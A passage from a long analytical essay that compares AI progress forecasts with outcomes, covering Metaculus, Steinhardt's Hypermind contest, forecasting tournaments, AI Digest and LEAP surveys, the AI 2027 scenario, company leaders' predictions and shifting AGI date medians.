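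One reading is that AI got better at tests faster than people expected, while its wider effects lagged behind. Prieto doubts this because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. For example, the computing questions included the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend on when conference deadlines fall, which would also explain why paper counts were harder to forecast here than in the 2021 review.

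When forecasts were too high, they were often much too high. The answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although with well-calibrated forecasts four times as many answers would fall in the second range. Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on how many people had forecast, or on whether a question closed a few months or about two years before its answer was known.

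Forecasters did better on an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. They were a mix of the site's best forecasters and AI safety experts, and they averaged a score of 1.77 on the 11 resolved questions about numbers and dates, with no consistent bias in either direction. Eleven questions are too few to show that the choice of forecasters explains the better result.

### Was the crowd near chance?

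In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported that the community's forecasts about AI were close to random. They had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with about 0.13 across all subjects. Metaculus replied that the community's score on AI was 0.207.

The two figures differ because they cover different questions. Metaculus had spread its AI questions over several overlapping categories. The 0.237 came from the critic's data on 33 yes/no questions in one category, while Metaculus combined four categories and got 64. If the 33 were all among the 64, the crowd must have scored about 0.175 on the other 31.

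Metaculus had the better case on which questions to include, since there is no reason to leave out half of them when measuring how well the site predicts AI. But its baseline was generous to the crowd. It compared the crowd's score of 0.207 on the 64 questions with the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Only 36.5% of the yes/no questions in the small category resolved Yes, so always saying 36.5% would have scored 0.232 there, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. If the 64 questions had a similar share of Yes answers, the crowd beat this baseline by about 0.025, compared with 0.043 for the baseline Metaculus used.

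Metaculus also ran a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score doesn't prove poor calibration. Even good calibration wouldn't show that the crowd knew much, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by staying close to the base rate.

The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 on the same small category, much better than the crowd. The gap was widest for early forecasts. A year before the answer was known, the crowd scored 0.254 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.107, but only 13 questions had been open that long, so a few surprising answers could account for much of the difference. On all 64 questions, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

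The crowd did better on the 88 resolved AI questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to 0–1 and scored forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.096, and an even spread over the range would have scored 0.172. An even spread is easy to beat, however, because question writers usually leave room for very unlikely answers at both ends.

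### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters made much larger errors in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. On Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts, 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
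|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected, but their video forecast was close.

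Google published its Minerva model on the day the MATH question closed, raising the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The forecasts for later years were too low regardless of this timing. In 2021 the participants expected 21% in June 2023 and 52% in June 2025. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, and the official answer to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) was 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

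The contest's design may explain some of the error. Prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a group of forecasters with a strong record, who had no such limit. They forecast MATH scores for 2026, and Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecasts. Both they and Steinhardt had expected much slower progress. In 2021, he was surprised that anyone predicted more than 50% by 2025.

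In the follow-up, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared forecasts that several groups had made in the second half of 2022 for MATH and MMLU. He ranked them in this order:

1. The Metaculus crowd, slightly ahead of Steinhardt himself.
2. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran.
3. Superforecasters in the same tournament.
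4. The Hypermind forecasters.

The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him. The reasons he had published in advance included most of the ways in which models improved at MATH, but he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters' median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

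The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on two benchmarks and Steinhardt, who drew it up, was also a contestant. The tournament's participants had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so he judged them largely by comparing their 2024 forecasts with Metaculus' newer ones, which favours Metaculus. Most of these forecasters also knew about Minerva, which gave them a large advantage over those who made predictions in 2021. Before the superforecasters revised their answers, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%.

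The Hypermind forecasters did poorly regardless of this comparison, because the MMLU result was far outside the range of their own forecasts for 2023. They had also answered up to a month later than Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd, so they had more information available.

### How much the choice of questions explains

Looking at each subject separately helps reconcile the balanced record on mixed questions with the large misses on MATH and MMLU. In the 2016 survey, ten of the 32 tasks involved games or robots. The experts gave AI at least an even chance of doing five of these within five and a half years, but by 2023 it had done only one, poker. They gave AI an even chance of being able to write Python code, answer open-ended questions, answer questions with no agreed answer and explain game moves within ten years. Levermore judged that AI could do all four in less than seven years.

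In the AI Impacts survey, experts looked too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language and coding tasks. The survey had enough of both kinds of question for the errors to cancel out, as did Prieto's tournament. Steinhardt's contest covered only four benchmarks, and two of them tested language models when those models were improving very quickly. Benchmark designers also prefer tests that existing systems do badly on, which leave the most room for scores to exceed forecasts.

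The choice of questions therefore explains most of the disagreement about whether forecasters underestimated or overestimated the speed of progress, but it doesn't explain their overconfidence. A forecast of 12.7% with a 90% range that excluded the actual result of 50.3% was poor regardless of how forecasts on other questions turned out. The 2021 review also found that ranges were too narrow on questions where forecasts didn't lean towards too slow or too fast. The 2016 survey did better because its ranges were very wide, with the experts' 10% and 90% points for a typical task ten or fifteen years apart.

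The harder Metaculus question on AGI requires written tests and a robot that assembles a model car. It resolves only when a single system can do both, unless the developers or a committee settle it first. On this record, people in 2016 expected the written part too late and the robot too early, so moving an AGI forecast to an earlier date is not enough to correct for these old errors.

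## How forecasts made since 2022 turned out

Some forecasters who had underestimated language models before 2022 later corrected themselves. Several hundred people who answered an online survey around the end of 2024 forecast some of the next year's benchmark scores almost exactly. A year later, a panel of recognised experts still underestimated progress on one programming test, and a model soon scored more than double their forecast. But AI company leaders promised changes to programming and office work that didn't arrive on time.

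### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

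On four AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what then happened:

- **MATH:** experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3%.
- **MMLU:** experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2%.
- **QuALITY (questions about long passages of text):** experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1%.
- **Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025:** experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3%.

AI systems reached the olympiad standard in July 2025. The experts had not expected this until 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

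The experts gave the four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are much weaker evidence for preferring the experts on AI than four independent results would be. If the questions had been independent, the experts would have given the whole set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts.

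Experts also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the experts' median was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people tend to expect a lot from the field they work in, which made experts' forecasts of AI more accurate after 2022.

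Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

However, the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On MATH or the olympiad, forecasting no change would have been badly wrong. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

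The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-range dangers to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero for every kind of risk. The results therefore don't support the claim that better forecasters worry more about AI, or that they worry less. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

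### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest ran its first yearly survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports 421 respondents, and the final leaderboard ranks 413. Most respondents came from the site's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three-quarters had worked on AI or studied it, usually for five years or less. The group's median date for human-level AI was 2030, and it expected much faster progress than most AI researchers do.

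According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts were almost exact on two of the five benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a strong human solution scores 1, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low on both OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60%, against 72.6%), and Cybench, a set of hacking problems (62%, against 82%).

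The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. The record was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% while people were still answering. Of the 413 ranked forecasters, 275 answered after that, so most only had to foresee a rise from 24% to about 40%. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model's attempts at five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better. Some participants forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average that the test's problems allow, so they hadn't looked closely at the test.

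The forecast error on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the test more than AI's abilities. Epoch doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%, because earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied that at least 16% were.

Many participants thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because these would attract scrutiny. Others said the test was hard but didn't consider how quickly scores were rising.

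The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its own models. Participants gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would go from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy level would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question didn't count.) The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though it rests on only three questions. Most of that score comes from the 30% forecast. Many participants had argued that models wouldn't invent new threats, which seems to have been right, but a model could also reach the high level by helping people with only basic training create known ones.

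Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants reasoned that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold.

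By contrast, participants overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the actual figure was 0.625%.

Even very good forecasters underestimated the rise in revenue. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, had forecast $17 billion. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She remarked that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's usefulness.

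### LEAP's early results and the forecasts for 2026

Few forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, can be scored yet because most of its questions are about 2030 or later. But some of its forecasts for 2026 have already turned out too low.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the highest score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Because the question is about the highest score, the answer can't fall below 33% even if later problem sets are harder.

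According to a reader of the institute's article, each of the four leading models had solved one of the set's 15 problems when the panel answered, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but the jump from 7% to 33% exaggerates how much AI had improved, because the four earlier models had already solved 20% between them.

LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. By May the record was 3 hours 6 minutes, which was 18 minutes short with more than seven months left. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panel member who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this forecast as already beaten. He rounds it to three hours and says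 that AI reached that in April. His own forecast was six hours, which would be about right if the horizon took seven months to double.

Other forecasts for 2026 also look too low so far. Cotra, whose forecasts for most benchmarks had been too high the year before, predicted about 80% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. Todd reports 94% by September, although some of that may be because Epoch corrected the test in June. Cotra also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so growth would have to almost stop for her forecast to be right. The July figure was already within her range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

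AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed in January and its questions cover the whole year, so it has no final results yet.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains dozens of predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compare its predictions for 2025 with what happened and conclude that measurable progress went at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

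The figure is an average of multipliers. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity changed as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, which a simple calculation puts at a pace of about 0.2. Lifland and Kokotajlo group the predictions into categories and average over those, which gives between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider that a worse measure, but the choice matters a lot, because a year of the scenario takes nearly 21 months at 58% and about 14 at 84%.

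Some of the multipliers are uncertain too. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research from AI tools also counts as behind schedule, mainly because the group now thinks it was smaller at the start of 2025 than they had assumed.

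OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast in the scenario. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies in the scenario reached that value.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and were sometimes generous on the descriptive predictions. They judged most of these to be on pace, including one that coding agents would take instructions through Slack and Teams, although they don't think this happened much. But the headline number is unfavorable to their forecast, and they published the spreadsheet. In July 2026, after more results had come in, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and Todd cites a still later range of 70% to 90%. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group has since moved its timelines earlier again.

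Kokotajlo's own median date was later than the scenario's, but even the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. The forecast was $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Company leaders on code and agents

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) puts the first deadline between June and September 2025.

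AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades well-known predictions, marks Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code as missed. The site's author is unnamed and uses two AI models to check the verdicts, so its grades need independent support. This verdict is probably right. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*, Anthropic had disclosed by January 2026 that AI was writing the majority of its code, which suggests a share below 90%, and few companies can have had better access to coding models. However, Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and nobody measures the share for the whole world.

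In January 2026 Amodei said at Davos that AI would take over most of software engineers' work in six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. This is a bigger claim than his earlier prediction, because besides writing code, engineers decide what to build, review each other's work and find out why a system failed. Webmatrices, though, treats it as the old prediction with a new deadline.

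Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 is even harder to grade. AI Forecast Ledger and the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025*, both count it as a miss. But a software developer commenting on Newport's article wrote that the industry had "genuinely changed", while warning that such tools weren't magic. Altman was roughly right if joining the workforce means that programmers use agents every day, but wrong if it means that companies use agents in place of staff across many kinds of office work.

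AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four of them as misses. The only hit was the olympiad gold medal, on which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against the researcher Paul Christiano. The five are a poor sample because the site chooses "the loudest" predictions. It also has to supply its own grading criteria. For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but the site graded him on whether radiologists had lost their jobs. Their number grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which refutes his advice to stop training radiologists but doesn't show how accurately AI could read a scan.

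Anthropic's most ambitious prediction is only now reaching its deadline. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives reasons to doubt this prediction.

### Todd's comparison

Todd's article, from 24 October 2026, covers the previous 18 months. He concludes that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

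In March 2025 he published an article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, which included some informal forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He judges that about three of these were on track and three or four underestimated the pace of progress. Later that year he joined LEAP and made formal forecasts, including FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. The actual score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23%, higher than most of the panel. He says the actual score at the end of 2025 was 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems, but the Forecasting Research Institute had reported five.

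In two of his formal forecasts, Todd predicted much slower progress than occurred. The outcomes of the other three fell within his stated ranges, including those for revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI's help. Most forecasters had expected that share to be 4% at the end of 2025, but it was 5.7%.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to reach 8% next than 6%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts improved.

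The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP's experts were more hopeful, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would substantially help with such a problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians haven't validated it, and Todd says validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the median date in the AI Impacts survey was about 28 years too late.

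### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Fourteen forecasts from the tournament, the surveys, *AI 2027*, Amodei and Todd include errors in both directions. "Too slow" means that the change came faster or went further than the forecast:

| Forecast | Date made | Result | Direction of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters: 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | June–October 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
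| AI Digest survey: 40% on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | 40.7% | About right | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey: 1.1 on RE-Bench, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | 1.13 | About right | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey: 60% on OSWorld, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | 72.6% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
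| AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | 82% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey: $16 billion revenue for three companies, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest survey: 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | November 2024–January 2025 | 0.625% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Not by September 2025 | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
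| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: $18 billion revenue for OpenAI in 2025 | April 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: $38 billion revenue for the largest company, September 2026 | April 2025 | About $65 billion | Too slow | Todd |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
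| LEAP experts: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | November–December 2025 | At least 33% | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |

Eight of the fourteen forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, four predicted faster progress, and two were about right. These results support Todd's view, but less strongly than "almost everyone" suggests.

Todd also wrote at a time of year that favoured his conclusion. In October 2026, a forecast of the highest score by the end of the year could already have been proved too low, but not yet too high. The one forecast he thinks may prove too optimistic, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, was still open. The AI Digest questions avoid this problem because they all covered the same completed year, and their errors were more mixed. However, timing can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94% against a forecast of 32%.

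The results also depend on which measures were chosen. Todd took most of his examples from his own forecasts and from LEAP questions about quantities that people in AI already follow. About half of the AI Digest survey was on benchmarks related to AI research, because its organisers wanted to track whether AI was beginning to automate that research. Developers work hard to raise scores on such benchmarks. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include some tasks that developers are less likely to train for. She expected that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. Todd's case would be much stronger if forecasters also underestimated progress on tasks like these.

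A few surprises explain most of the tendency to forecast too slowly. Three of the eight slow forecasts in the table were about revenue, and two were about mathematics. Todd's explanation implies that many of the errors had the same cause, since anyone who expected the faster trend after 2024 to fade would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. The AI Digest participants mostly avoided this error. In the winter of 2024–25 they forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath within a year, while Todd, more than six months later, forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

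His judgement of company leaders seems too kind. If something due in six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long as predicted. Events were moving at 65% to 75% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so they were taking about one and a half times as long. The leaders were still closer than the researchers who expected major mathematical results in the 2050s. But a reader who took Amodei's statement about code literally in March 2025 and planned that September's hiring around it would have made a costly mistake.

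AI's benchmark scores have risen quickly, but there has been no large change in GDP or employment. Todd and most other forecasters expected none by now. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and finds it all the more puzzling that economic growth and job losses haven't followed. AI revenue is far higher than forecasters expected, but some of it comes from customers' experiments that may never make anyone more productive.

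The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI on their own staff's tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models give horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. METR had warned of a gap of up to ten times, because its task lengths come from skilled programmers who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project would finish much sooner. Even a tenfold gap would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

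Naam also reports that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. This is harder to interpret, because staff probably give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving quickly. A forecast of METR's measure can also be right while the work inside a company changes more slowly. *AI 2027* had said that benchmark times and real working times might differ a lot, and Naam's figures suggest that they do. LEAP's experts could therefore have underestimated METR's time horizon without underestimating how much of an engineer's job AI can do.

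## How forecast dates for AGI have moved

Most forecasts of AGI are still open, so the only ones anybody can check are those whose dates have already passed.

### Predictions that have expired

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

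People repeat these predictions because they were so wrong, which makes them a biased sample. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic, starting with 257 published predictions about AI that a research institute had collected. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of the 95 put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

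Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecast dates looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted people by occupation, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did.

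That mistake doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, but it also has an innocent explanation. People who expect AI in two centuries have little reason to publish a date, so collections of published dates contain few of their forecasts.

Recent predictions have had much shorter deadlines. Musk claimed that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss. According to TechBullion, he then changed the year to 2026, and at Davos in January 2026 he said AGI could arrive by the end of that year. His forecasts have therefore kept AGI about a year away. TechBullion also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027.

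Traders have been more cautious than Musk about short deadlines. Manifold has a series of markets on whether AGI will arrive before a given year, all with the same description. The markets for 2024 and 2025 resolved No. The market for 2026, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, stood at 5% in April 2025 and at 1.1% on 1 November.

Dates forecast by crowds have also passed. When someone on Manifold created a market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. That day passed and the Metaculus question stayed open. This is very weak evidence against the forecasters, because a median is a date they think has a 50% chance of passing without the event.

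### The two Metaculus medians since 2020

Both Metaculus questions about general AI opened in 2020. TechBullion puts the median forecast at that time about 50 years ahead, near 2070. The article gives the wrong date for AI Impacts' 2023 survey (2040 instead of 2047), so its 2020 figure is only a rough guide. By the end of 2024 the median for the harder question was around 2032, so most of the change came in the four years when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

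Saved copies of the Metaculus pages show how the forecasts changed next. A copy can be older than its save date, but the number of forecasters grows over time, which helps to put the copies in order.

| Date | "Weakly general" median | Harder question, median | Harder question, chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | – |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | 61% |
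| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | 71% |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 57% |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 62% |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | – |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | just over 75% |

The percentages for the earlier dates come from drawing a straight line between the median and the 75% point. They are probably a little low, because forecasters usually put more probability on the years just after the median than on later ones.

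The median date for the harder question moved 21 months earlier between the December 2024 and February 2025 copies of the Metaculus page. By October 2025 it had moved more than three years later, and it had barely changed by February 2026, the date of the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. AGI forecasts moved earlier from 2020 to early 2025 and again in the summer and autumn of 2026. In between, they moved later or stayed roughly the same.

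The median date for the easier question moved differently. It was October 2027 in an older copy of Anthony's question, with 1,523 forecasters, and December 2026 in the Metaculus copy from December 2024, with 1,554. It then moved later, to spring 2027 in July 2025, when Anthony's question had 1,663 forecasters, and to August 2028 by July 2026.

### Why the easier date moved later while AI improved

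The main reason is probably that time passed and the question didn't resolve. On 31 August 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question looked like this:

- a 25% chance before 9 January 2026
- a 50% chance before 19 April 2027
- a 75% chance before 5 June 2030.

If no system has qualified by 9 January 2026, the 25% probability that the old forecast gave to earlier dates is ruled out. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, which is the 25% ruled out plus half of the remaining 75%. A straight line between the old median and the old 75% point puts this date in November 2028. A forecaster who learned only that the event hadn't happened yet should therefore have moved her median later by about 19 months.

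The crowd moved its median date less than that, to 23 June 2028 in the Metaculus copy from 20 June 2026, although another five months had passed. Better AI systems probably made the forecasters more optimistic, but not enough to offset the time that had passed. The calculation is rough because a system already public in January 2026 could still turn out to have qualified, and because the June and August forecasters weren't all the same people.

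A second reason is that the question relies on old-fashioned tests. Models improved for a year while nobody ran the required test on Montezuma's Revenge, which gave forecasters grounds to expect a longer wait. Metaculus lets users vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast, but these don't explain much. In October 2025, one of the most popular on Anthony's question, with 22 votes, was a joke about an AI enrolling at a Vienna art school.

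Between July and October 2026, both medians moved earlier, by nearly a year for the easier question and about two years for the harder one. The most likely cause is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra during that time. In the Metaculus copy from 26 October, the 25% point for weakly general AI is 23 September 2026, so the crowd puts more than a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. This supports that explanation, because some forecasters must think that a system the public already knows about, perhaps Astra, will turn out to meet the criteria. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

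The Metaculus dates also fit together badly. A third question is how many months will separate weakly general AI from the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2026 its median was 28.1 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the harder AGI question. A year earlier, the same calculation gave July 2030, nearly three years before the harder question's median of June 2033. Adding medians is inexact, and only 357 people had answered the third question, but it would still be strange for superintelligence to come before a system that can chat for two hours and assemble a model car. Forecasters may be allowing for slow progress in robotics or a long wait until somebody runs the tests, or they may answer each question without checking it against the others.

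### AI researchers and the two phrasings

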